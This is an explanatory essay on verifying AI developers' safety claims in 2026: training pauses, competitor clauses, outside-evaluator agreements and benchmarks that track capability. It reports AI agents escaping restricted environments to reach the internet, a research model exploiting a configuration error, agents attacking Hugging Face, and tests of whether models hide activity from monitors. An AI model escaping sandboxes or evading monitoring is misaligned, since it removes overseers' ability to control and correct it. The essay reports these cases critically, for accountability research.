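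OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September 2026 after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The company launched a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Its customers therefore waited at most seven extra weeks for a new version of Astra.

Independent researchers mostly approved of OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, and found it peculiar that people debated the decision. He added that the published information didn't show how likely this model was to cause harm. An outsider can estimate how many weeks the hold delayed OpenAI, but not how much danger it prevented. Fazl Barez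 of Oxford University welcomed the decision, but said that such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process.

### The training pauses of 2026

A claim of urgency is strongest against pausing training, because every week of a full pause could put the next model a week behind. Until 2026 there was little evidence of how much time a leading developer loses to such a pause, but several have now taken place.

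| Company | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Some of its riskier training | Several weeks, announced on 31 August |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, from 20 September to 1 October |
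| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text and other data. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results.

OpenAI's August pause, which followed the Hugging Face incident, was only partial. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued. OpenAI also slowed work on Astra because early tests suggested that the model might be dangerously good at hacking, and the company's safety framework required stronger safeguards first. Anthropic at first suggested that it didn't need a similar pause because its guardrails prevented the behaviour that might require one, according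 to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic announced its own pause twelve days after that report.

OpenAI's September training pause began after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company resumed training on 1 October but didn't announce this until 23 October, so for three weeks anyone who cited the pause as still in force would have been wrong.

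During those 11 days, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. They found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape and reach the internet, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI says it fixed these flaws before restarting, and that the agents found no easy way to reach the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors. For the break-even test, this is useful evidence that a company can find serious defects during a short pause, at least if it has just had two escapes.

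### What the companies lost by pausing

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it restarted its largest run. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, called it the world's most intelligent model. In November, OpenAI claimed that GPT-6.2 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on a test of professional work, at about 5% of the cost. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that the leaderboard had left out nine of the 122 tasks for Claude, so the two scores didn't cover quite the same work.

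Rankings by outsiders are less favorable to OpenAI. It ranked first on Epoch AI's index in May, before any of the pauses, but behind Anthropic on the Artificial Analysis index in late November. OpenAI may have lost first place, although the two rankings aren't directly comparable. Anthropic seems to have moved up even though it also paused some training. Neither company fell behind a Chinese one.

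This is weak evidence that pauses do little to set a company back. Astra came out so soon after the August pause that OpenAI must have done most of the model's training beforehand. The model came from the company's largest training run yet, on more than 100,000 chips, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the run that the company held until 28 August was for future versions. Any loss of capability would therefore show up in later models. Anthropic's six-week delay hasn't finished, and its effect may not be visible until well into 2027.

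Both companies paused within a few weeks of each other, so their relative positions are also weak evidence of what would happen to a company that paused alone. The gap between them doesn't show how much time either one lost.

OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Anthropic's Amodei described "costly delays" to internal and commercial launches, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Neither company has published a figure that would let an outsider check these claims, such as how many weeks later it now expects its next model.

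The pauses are more useful as evidence against an extreme version of the argument from competition, that any interruption to training would give China the lead. OpenAI stopped important parts of its training twice in one summer and autumn and stayed ahead of every Chinese company. The two stops with known lengths total 25 days, which is too short to predict the effect of a six-month pause, and they don't show that OpenAI could do the same every year and stay ahead.

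### Whether a pause took place at all

Outsiders usually can't tell how long a safety measure delayed a project, because they see only the new date and not the original one. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) discusses Amodei's announcement that Anthropic had moved pretraining from November to January. One reader asked whether this might be safety-washing, since Anthropic may have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. In that case, Anthropic would have lost almost no time. Another reader replied that faking a pause would be so egregious that an employee would probably expose it.

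Anthropic's stock market listing documents are better evidence that its schedule changed. In them, the company had already told investors on 26 October that it had postponed the pretraining of a new model "for more than a month". A false statement in a prospectus can bring legal penalties, which makes the claim more credible, and even Tech Trenches accepts it as evidence of a schedule change. The statement doesn't show how much progress the company gave up. Tech Trenches also points out that Anthropic released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, so it was still releasing products while the training run was postponed.

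The rise of about 7% in Anthropic's share price on the morning of the announcement is poor evidence of whether investors expected the delay to do much harm, because index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons.

A developer that wants outsiders to believe it paused can give its original schedule to an independent evaluator beforehand. The evaluator could later confirm how many weeks the pause took without publishing the company's plans. The same record would help test claims of urgency, because it would show how often the company's launches slip for ordinary reasons. A developer that regularly loses three weeks to software bugs will find it hard to argue that a three-week delay for a safety test would be a disaster.

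### Delays of weeks and delays of years

Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Yet he also calls for slowing down, and his own company put off a training run. These positions are consistent, because an argument against stopping altogether is not an argument against waiting six weeks. If someone asks for a six-week test, warning about a halt to AI development does not address the request.

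How long a company is willing to wait also depends on whether its rivals have to wait too. Anthropic now waits 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research that would make future models more capable. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days and wants Congress to require this of every frontier developer. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from competitors and investors. If that is correct, this pressure shortens the wait by 46 to 76 days per model, and a law that bound all American developers could remove much of it. Chinese competition would remain, but by most estimates American developers lead Chinese companies by more than 90 days.

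Some critics think far longer delays are necessary. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowing down, because nobody is close to knowing how to align superintelligent AI. He accepts that the American lead over China is much shorter than that. He therefore wants a pause as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, followed by negotiations. If those failed, he would want the United States to resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China.

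Even one advocate of a slowdown lasting years considers competition with China a serious objection to it. His plan therefore requires an agreement with China, whereas a developer can run a three-week test without one.

### A three-week test against two leads

Suppose an outside test takes three weeks, and a developer leads its nearest rival by four months, or about 17 weeks. If the developer starts the test only after the model is finished and does nothing else during the test, it launches three weeks later and still leads by about 14 weeks. The rival can't overtake it during the delay, so the first premise of the claim of urgency is false.

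If the lead is only three weeks, over a rival that is about to launch, the same test uses up the whole lead and both models come out on the same day. The table shows two other cases, assuming the rival keeps to its schedule.

| How the test goes | Delay | Left of a 17-week lead | Left of a 3-week lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts when the model is finished | 3 weeks | 14 weeks | None |
| Starts two weeks before the model is finished | 1 week | 16 weeks | 2 weeks |
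| Starts when the model is finished and finds a defect that takes four weeks to fix | 7 weeks | 10 weeks | 4 weeks behind |

A company with a short lead over its competitors can keep most of that lead by starting safety tests early. This takes planning, so a chief executive who says in the last week before release that there is no time for a test may be right, but only because she started too late. An observer can ask when the company first contacted the testers.

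The last row shows why a developer with a short lead may be afraid of a test. But the four extra weeks are due to the defect, and the developer would need them only if the test found something serious. Anyone who counts those weeks as time spent on testing is assuming that the company would otherwise sell the model with the defect.

With a three-week lead, the chief executive would lose first place, as she claims, if she can't start early. She can add that the public will soon have a similarly capable model from her rival whether or not she waits, which makes her caution somewhat less valuable. Her caution still has some value, because her model may have a defect that the rival's lacks.

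If both companies had to run the test, she would keep her three-week lead, and customers would wait three weeks longer for both models.

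## How to check a developer's promises against its conduct

A chief executive who says that only her rivals stop her from running a safety test should be willing to accept a rule that requires them to run it too. She can also state in advance which result would make her company stop, and let outsiders check whether it did. A developer that refuses to do any of these things probably has another reason for skipping the test, such as its cost or fear of the results.

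A developer may in good faith oppose a rule or refuse an outsider access to its systems, because a legislature can draft a rule badly and an outsider can leak company secrets. But a developer with such an objection can propose a better rule or a stricter confidentiality agreement, and an observer can check whether it has.

### Which promises are hard to fake

A large expense isn't always a costly signal. A safety conference, for example, costs a careless developer as much as a careful one, so either might hold one. Inviting an outside evaluator can be more revealing.

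Suppose inviting an outside evaluator raises a developer's reputation by 20 points, and a published scandal lowers it by 100. The evaluator has a 5% chance of finding a scandal at a careful developer and a 60% chance at a careless one. The careful developer sends the invitation because its expected loss of 5 points is smaller than the gain of 20, while the careless one doesn't because its expected loss is 60. An outsider who sees an invitation can conclude that the developer is probably careful.

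If the contract lets the developer delete 70% of damaging findings, the careless developer's expected loss falls from 60 to 18. It then also gains from inviting an evaluator, so outsiders can no longer use the invitation to distinguish it from a careful developer. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why the terms of an evaluation agreement matter more than its announcement.

| Act | Cost to a developer that doesn't mean it |
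|---|---|
| Signing a letter or praising a rival's proposal | Almost none |
| Publishing a safety framework that it can rewrite | Some criticism when it rewrites it |
| Describing a delay in a stock market prospectus | Legal penalties if the description is false |
| Holding back a finished model | Lost sales |
| Letting outsiders publish unfavourable findings | Damage to its reputation |
| Helping to pass a specific law that covers its own models | It has to obey the law |

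Developers can easily rewrite their frameworks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had gone through nine versions by July 2026, five of them since February. Some changes made the policy stricter. In April, for instance, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request an outside review of its risk reports.

Anthropic has also relaxed its safety policy without mentioning rivals. In October 2024 Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had finished its latest tests three days after a three-month deadline. It then extended the deadline to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. In May 2025 it narrowed one of its security standards, which no longer had to cover model theft by sophisticated insiders. Both decisions may have been sensible, but an observer who looks only for mentions of competition would miss them. To catch such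 changes, an observer needs to keep a dated copy of each promise and compare it with the next version. Anthropic makes this fairly easy by publishing a list of changes.

Developers commonly cite secrecy as a reason to keep outsiders away, but this reason is weak for some tests. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes private safety tests in which, according to three Google DeepMind researchers, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The secure computation for a confidential biosecurity test took just over a minute, so a developer can't easily object that such a test takes too long. However, the test shows only how a model answers, not how the company behaves.

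### What competitor clauses allow

A competitor clause is a provision in a safety framework that lets the developer relax a safeguard because of what rivals do. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a detailed one. It applies when another developer builds or releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. Once OpenAI has "rigorously" confirmed this, it can lower its own safeguards against the same danger, but only if:

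- it judges that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it stays more protective than the other developer and shares information to prove it.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause when OpenAI published it. They objected to a line in the company's announcement saying that if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI gave the conditions in the next sentence, so the clause is stricter than that line alone suggests.

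The conditions are still less demanding than they look. Suppose a rival's filter blocks 20% of dangerous requests and OpenAI's blocks 95%. OpenAI could weaken its filter until it blocked 25% and remain more protective than the rival. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent this, and OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met that condition. A staff group makes a recommendation, the chief executive or someone he designates decides, and the board can reverse the decision.

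OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. When the staff group judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers, among other factors, the risk that other companies' models already pose. OpenAI doesn't have to announce it if this lowers its standard. It does promise to publish its reasoning for major launches, so an observer should check that reasoning as well as any formal announcement.

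Google DeepMind also takes other developers' models into account. Under version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), it decides whether to release a model that could help with an attack partly by looking at the models that are already public. If they are similarly capable and have few safeguards, the company reasons that its own release probably adds little risk. It can also treat its protection against theft as adequate if that protection matches what other developers give to similar models. Neither decision is subject to the conditions in OpenAI's clause, which requires OpenAI to do better than the rival and to tell the public. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* judged the new version better overall, but criticised its reliance on internal judgement "with limited external accountability".

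The reasoning about added risk is sound for one company but misleading when applied to a whole industry. If five companies release similar models with weak filters, each can truthfully say that its own model adds little risk, because people could use the other four. Yet the public would be much safer if all five had strong filters. Google DeepMind partly acknowledges this when it writes that some safeguards benefit society only if every relevant company adopts them.

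Meta reworded its promise to stop development. Version 1.1 of its framework said that if a model reached the critical risk threshold and nobody could mitigate the risk, "we will stop development" and take the measures listed in a table. In April 2026, Meta announced a "more rigorous" version in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The matching sentence in the new version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, no longer mentions stopping. At the critical level, Meta now promises to continue development only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", and Meta itself decides whether they are. It also promises to protect such a model from theft only as far as is "commercially practicable".

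Meta's wording on rivals is stricter than Google DeepMind's in one respect. Its cyberattack scenarios compare a model with what attackers could do without any frontier AI, so a rival's dangerous model doesn't make Meta's look harmless. But one route to the critical level requires that the model could "uniquely enable" an attack. If a rival had already released a model that could enable the same attack, Meta could argue that its own wasn't unique and belonged in the "high" category. Meta would still have to reduce the risk before releasing the model, but could keep developing it in the meantime.

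### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Until February 2026 Anthropic promised "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". It dropped this pledge in version 3.0, arguing that the overall danger depends on every developer. If one paused while others carried on, it said, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic admitted that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

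GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports another reason, which concerns honesty more than competition. The old policy might have required Anthropic to pause if it declared that a model had crossed a danger threshold, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. Two weeks before changing the policy, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. A large penalty could distort a close decision like this one, though that doesn't show that Anthropic decided wrongly.

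The new policy replaces the pledge with promises that depend on competitors. These apply once Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or that coincides with a doubling in the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
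| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall safety, and to delay until it does |
| A competitor is close and can't make that argument, or the evidence is unclear | No promise to delay |

The last row is missing from Anthropic's own table, but it follows from the other two. It also covers the situation described in almost every claim of urgency, where a rival is close and less careful. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing even when its promises don't apply, and in April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to do so. That freedom is useful to Anthropic, but outsiders can't hold the company to it.

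Critics answer that a promise that lapses under competition is gone just when people need it. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues supports them, because in that model the leader cuts safety most when its rival is close. A legislator could have read the old pledge as a reason to expect a pause in a close race, but she can't read the new one that way.

Holden Karnofsky, who pushed for the change at Anthropic, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that the company had always been able to revise its policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He conceded that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for that. A commenter on the LessWrong post argued that the old text clearly read as unconditional, and that if the promise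 had always depended on other companies, Anthropic could have written that directly.

The commenter is right about how the old policy read, and Karnofsky is right that it protected the public less than it seemed to. Anthropic dropped the pledge before it had to choose between pausing and falling behind. A conditional promise that a company keeps may be better than an absolute one that it withdraws under pressure. Anthropic later delayed a training run by at least six weeks, which shows that it can pause without a pledge. But nobody could have predicted that delay from the policy, and a published promise is useful mainly because it helps people predict what a company will do.

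Anthropic has retained some promises that don't depend on what its rivals do. It commits to maintaining its current protections against helping people with basic scientific training make biological or chemical weapons. If it justifies a decision partly by comparing itself with other companies, it must publish that comparison in a risk report, along with what it did to encourage regulation. When the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. These requirements provide a stronger internal check than OpenAI's clause, and observers can ask for the report.

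These are the words on which each developer's position turns:

| Developer | Wording | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "at a level more protective than the other AI developer" | Weaker safeguards, as long as they stay above the rival's |
| Google DeepMind | "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low" | Releasing a model because similar ones are already public |
| Meta | "uniquely enable" | Possibly a lower risk category if a rival's model can do the same |
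| Anthropic | "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" | Ending a delay when a rival catches up |

The developers don't put a number on any of these phrases, so an observer can ask Anthropic how many months make a lead significant and OpenAI how much more protective it has to be. OpenAI comes closest to naming a stopping point. It promises to halt development of a model that reaches its "critical" level until it has specified adequate safeguards, although its competitor clause covers critical models too. For hacking, the critical level includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

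### Offers to slow down together

If Anthropic is right that a lone pause achieves little, the obvious next step is to seek other developers who will pause too. A letter called "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July 2026. Signing a letter commits its signers to little unless it names an act, a date and a way of checking. Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, named an act.

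*AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) describes the three steps he proposed. Developers would let independent evaluators work inside their companies, AI companies in democratic countries would coordinate their pace, and eventually governments around the world, including authoritarian ones, would coordinate too. Anthropic could take only the first step without waiting for anyone else, so letting in evaluators is the best test of whether it meant the proposal.

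Amodei limits the slowdown to the length of the American lead over China. This is more precise than most claims of urgency, because outsiders can compare it with published estimates. But he doesn't specify what would make Anthropic stop building, and his limit sets no minimum length for the slowdown. A developer could stay within it by slowing down for four months or for a few hours.

The essay also measures the lead differently from Anthropic's own policy, under which a close American competitor is enough to release the company from its promise to delay. The leading American developers are often within weeks of one another, so Anthropic may rarely have the clear lead that the promise requires. Coordination between American companies would help. Amodei also wants tighter controls on chips and better protection against theft, which he thinks could widen the American lead over the next three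 to five years and leave more time for safety.

He was less hopeful about an agreement with authoritarian governments. Kumari reports that he wanted either strong verification or terms so limited that cheating wouldn't give a country an existential military advantage. Countries might begin by banning certain dangerous uses of AI or testing models for acute risks, and perhaps later limit how fast AI can improve itself. He thought a broad agreement to slow development would be much harder because the temptation to cheat would be enormous.

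On 29 September six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, who opposed slowing down. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. None of the six can now object that its main American rivals haven't made the same promise. However, NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding", so it offers little reassurance to a company that suspects its rivals of cheating. The accord would be more credible if the auditors could publish what they found.

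### Altman's pledge and OpenAI's agreements

On the day Amodei's essay came out, Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's promise to give independent evaluators the same level of access as employees. OpenAI had long supported outside testing in principle. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) says that such assessments help confirm safety claims and protect against blind spots. But OpenAI's framework promised them only where the company thought a model warranted them, and "when available and feasible". Altman's pledge went much further, because an evaluator with an employee's access can look for problems that nobody has pointed out.

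Nine weeks later, on 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations. On his blog, thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz compared the agreements with the pledge.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI may request redactions |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
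| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

The assessors get a good deal of access. Apollo can study unreleased models, training data, records of how OpenAI intervened in training, and behaviour that its monitors flagged. METR can set its own priorities within the run it examines. OpenAI also plans a second, longer assessment by Transluce in early 2027, with access to more models and to information on how test results affect release decisions.

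Even so, Mowshowitz judged the access to be "nothing like employee level". The assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, they can talk only to certain people, and their work is temporary. None of them is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Suppose the company had promised to monitor all of its agents but switched the monitor off for a week to save computing power. Employees would probably read about it on Slack, but an assessor examining one training run might never hear of it.

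The METR agreement shows that the value of an outside assessment depends on who chooses its questions. METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour and asked to investigate internal incidents such as the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive". The two organisations also plan a wider assessment of OpenAI's monitoring but have yet to agree on its scope. Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI regulation, called the METR agreement extremely narrow, though he thought all four agreements were reasonable as a first step.

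Apollo's publication terms prevent a careless developer from deleting most of the bad news unnoticed, which the invented contract allowed. Apollo will publish two reports, including any questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, even evidence behind its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the missing material affects its conclusions.

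A rule about conversations is more restrictive. If an employee tells Apollo about a problem, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may disclose that, so readers would know that something was missing but not what. Some rule of this kind is reasonable, since employees can be mistaken, but this one gives OpenAI a lot of control over problems that leave no written record.

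Transluce's terms are harder to defend because they bar it from publishing results about models used only inside OpenAI. The public may therefore learn least about the systems that outsiders have no other way to test. This gap matters because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation.

OpenAI's dealings with Goodfire raise a question about Goodfire's independence. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's agreement with OpenAI looked much like contract work, although he was glad OpenAI was getting the help. Work done mainly for a developer's own researchers shouldn't count as an outside check on that developer.

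OpenAI described the agreements as the first phase of a programme. It said it had designed the rules with the assessors' input to balance deep access against security, confidentiality and the independence of the assessments, and that the field had not yet settled on standards for such work. The point about standards is fair because the practice is new, and confidentiality is a real concern, especially if an assessor works for several competing developers. But Altman made his pledge without these qualifications, and OpenAI could have asked assessors to sign the same confidentiality agreements as its staff.

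OpenAI also described the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz thought this was plausible but noted that the company didn't mention Altman's much stronger pledge. A developer that has made two promises can keep the weaker one and announce success, so an observer has to check the original wording of both. Mowshowitz hoped the pilot would lead to the access Altman had promised, and he gave OpenAI credit for voluntarily choosing credible partners.

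Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired were harsher. They had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and they argued that the new arrangements would make it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wanted to. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled seeing outside auditors bargain for small improvements in access during his last week at the company. When he asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment, nobody had a good answer. Balesni was describing negotiations he saw himself, and the published terms fit his account, though he may hold a grudge over his firing. The stated reason for the firings was that the researchers had improperly shared information during an outside safety collaboration. Mowshowitz saw a risk that the firings, justified or not, would make other employees reluctant to talk to assessors.

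A common scale would make such agreements easier to compare. AVERI, an auditing organisation led by Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, proposed one in January 2026. According to MINT Research, AVERI defined four levels of assurance and argued that credible audits need deep access. If developers had to state each agreement's level, they could less easily call both a six-week project and permanent access to their systems "embedded".

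### Anthropic's own pledge

If Anthropic's embedded evaluators have the access that Amodei described in November, the company has come closer to the September pledge than OpenAI has. But this is a chief executive's account of his own company. To compare the two fairly, an observer needs the same details about Anthropic's evaluators that OpenAI and its assessors gave about their arrangement: who the evaluators are, how long they stay, whom they can talk to, and who can remove text from their reports.

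Anthropic's policy of July 2026, which predates the pledge, sets a useful standard for outside reviewers of the company's risk reports. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they should not depend entirely on AI companies for their income. They see the report with almost nothing removed and can publish anything except confidential details, including concerns about Anthropic's conduct. But Anthropic has to arrange such a review only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one.

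Anthropic could make its pledge harder to abandon by writing embedded evaluators into the policy on the same terms. The board would then have to approve any retreat, and Anthropic would have to publish the change by the day it took effect. The company could still retreat, as it did from its pledge to pause, but outsiders would know when it did.

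## How to check claims that safety work has been done

Developers also answer critics by citing safety work they say they have done. They may say that a safety score improved, that they committed computing power to safety research, or that they tested a model and found it safe. Any of these claims can be true while the risk that critics raised stays the same.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

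AI models get better at most tests, including many safety benchmarks, as developers train them with more data and computing power. A company can therefore raise a safety score without doing any safety work. Ren and colleagues measured how closely safety scores follow general capability in 26 chat models and, in a separate analysis, 27 base models, which developers have not yet trained to follow instructions.

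Their method has three steps:

1. They collected each model's scores on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put the scores on the same scale.
2. They combined these into one capability score, using the weighting of the benchmarks that spreads the models out most. For chat models, this single score captured about 71% of the variation in the results.
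3. They ranked the models by capability and again by each safety benchmark, then compared the rankings. A correlation of 100% means the order is identical, and −100% means it is reversed.

Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. A safety benchmark that correlates about as strongly with capabilities is therefore hard to distinguish from another capability benchmark. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low. The table shows some of their results for chat models, scored so that higher is always safer.

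| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising superhuman AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that people wrote to get around safeguards | −31.4% |
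| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that could help with biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks in the study were closely correlated with capability. The last two rows are more worrying, because more capable models were more sycophantic and knew more about weapons. A developer that reports only benchmarks like those in the first three rows can show safety improving with every release while some dangers grow.

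Ren and colleagues give an example involving Google DeepMind and BBQ, a test of social bias. Part of BBQ asks questions that the text doesn't answer, so a biased model's guesses reveal its bias. In another part, the text does contain the answer, so a good score mostly requires reading comprehension. Scores on that part have a 76.8% correlation with capability. BBQ includes it only for comparison, but they say Google DeepMind reported it as a safety result.

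### An example with five models

Suppose five invented models have these scores:

| Model | Capability | Avoiding misconceptions | Refusing disguised weapons requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 88 | 55 |
| B | 75 | 80 | 70 |
| C | 60 | 81 | 40 |
| D | 45 | 62 | 75 |
| E | 30 | 50 | 60 |

To get the correlation, take the difference d between each model's capability rank and its safety rank, square the differences and add them up. With n models,

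correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1)).

For misconceptions, only B and C swap places, so the squared differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 90%. For weapons requests, the differences are 3, 0, 2, 3 and 2, so their squares add up to 26 and the correlation is 1 − 156/120, or −30%.

Suppose a company makes both model B and its successor, model A. It can truthfully announce that its score for avoiding misconceptions rose from 80 to 88, although anyone would expect such a rise from a more capable model. But A refuses fewer disguised weapons requests than B did. An observer can ask the company how closely scores on its chosen benchmark track capability, and which other safety benchmarks it ran.

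### Objections to the method

A benchmark that tracks capability can still measure something that matters. If a chatbot gives wrong medical advice less often because it knows more medicine, its users are safer. Ren and colleagues would still call it safetywashing to present this as safety research, since the work improved safety no more than it improved everything else. But the company can fairly report fewer medical errors, as long as it doesn't offer the score as evidence about some other risk.

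A low correlation with capability doesn't show that a benchmark is good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. Scores assigned by coin toss would have a correlation of about zero.

A developer that wants credit for a safety technique should publish results for one model with and without it, because comparisons between different models can mislead. The Brier score, a common measure of how well a model judges its own certainty, is an example. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always says it is 60% sure, while another is right 90% of the time and always says it is 90% sure. Both judge their own reliability perfectly, but their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.09, where lower is better, because the score also improves with accuracy. A company that used it to compare the two models would mistake accuracy for good judgement. The score works better for comparing two techniques on the same model.

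### What later studies found

Ren and colleagues suspected that tests of what a model knows about ethics track capability more closely than tests of how it behaves. *PropensityBench* (2025) supports this, reporting only a weak correlation between models' tendency towards dangerous behaviour and their popularity ratings on Arena. Claude 4 Sonnet had a high rating but was much less prone to dangerous behaviour than most models rated above it. The comparison is rough because Arena ratings are an imperfect measure of capability. Ren and colleagues reported a 62.1% correlation between the ratings and capability.

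*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) also found large differences between models, with scores ranging from 0.17 for Mistral Large to 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5. DeepSeek's R1, which reasons before answering, scored slightly lower than the company's V3.2 without reasoning, though a single pair of models is weak evidence. Updated prompts were harder on average than the old ones, so a good score on an ageing benchmark may overstate a model's safety.

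*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) questions whether such scores are interchangeable. It covers four benchmarks for AI agents and up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. On one benchmark, R-Judge, a program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.690 and beat five of the 21 models with valid results, although all five could distinguish safe cases from unsafe ones. Three of the benchmarks ranked the same 18 models differently, so a developer could choose the one that ranked its model highest.

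The same audit also shows that small samples can mislead. Among seven models, doing well on R-Judge seemed to go with doing badly on AgentHarm, another of the benchmarks, with a correlation of −64%. Among 18 models, the correlation was 2%. AgentHarm agreed fairly well, at 72%, with a separate test of whether models comply with harmful requests. That suggests the two measure the same behaviour, but not that either measures safety in general.

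*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) explains that many benchmarks only count how often a model refuses harmful requests. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score and be useless, so newer benchmarks also reward helpful answers. Real safety work can also reduce a model's accuracy, according to research cited in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The same report notes that developers of frontier models rarely publish results on responsible-AI benchmarks, so an observer will often have no score to check.

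### The computing power that OpenAI promised

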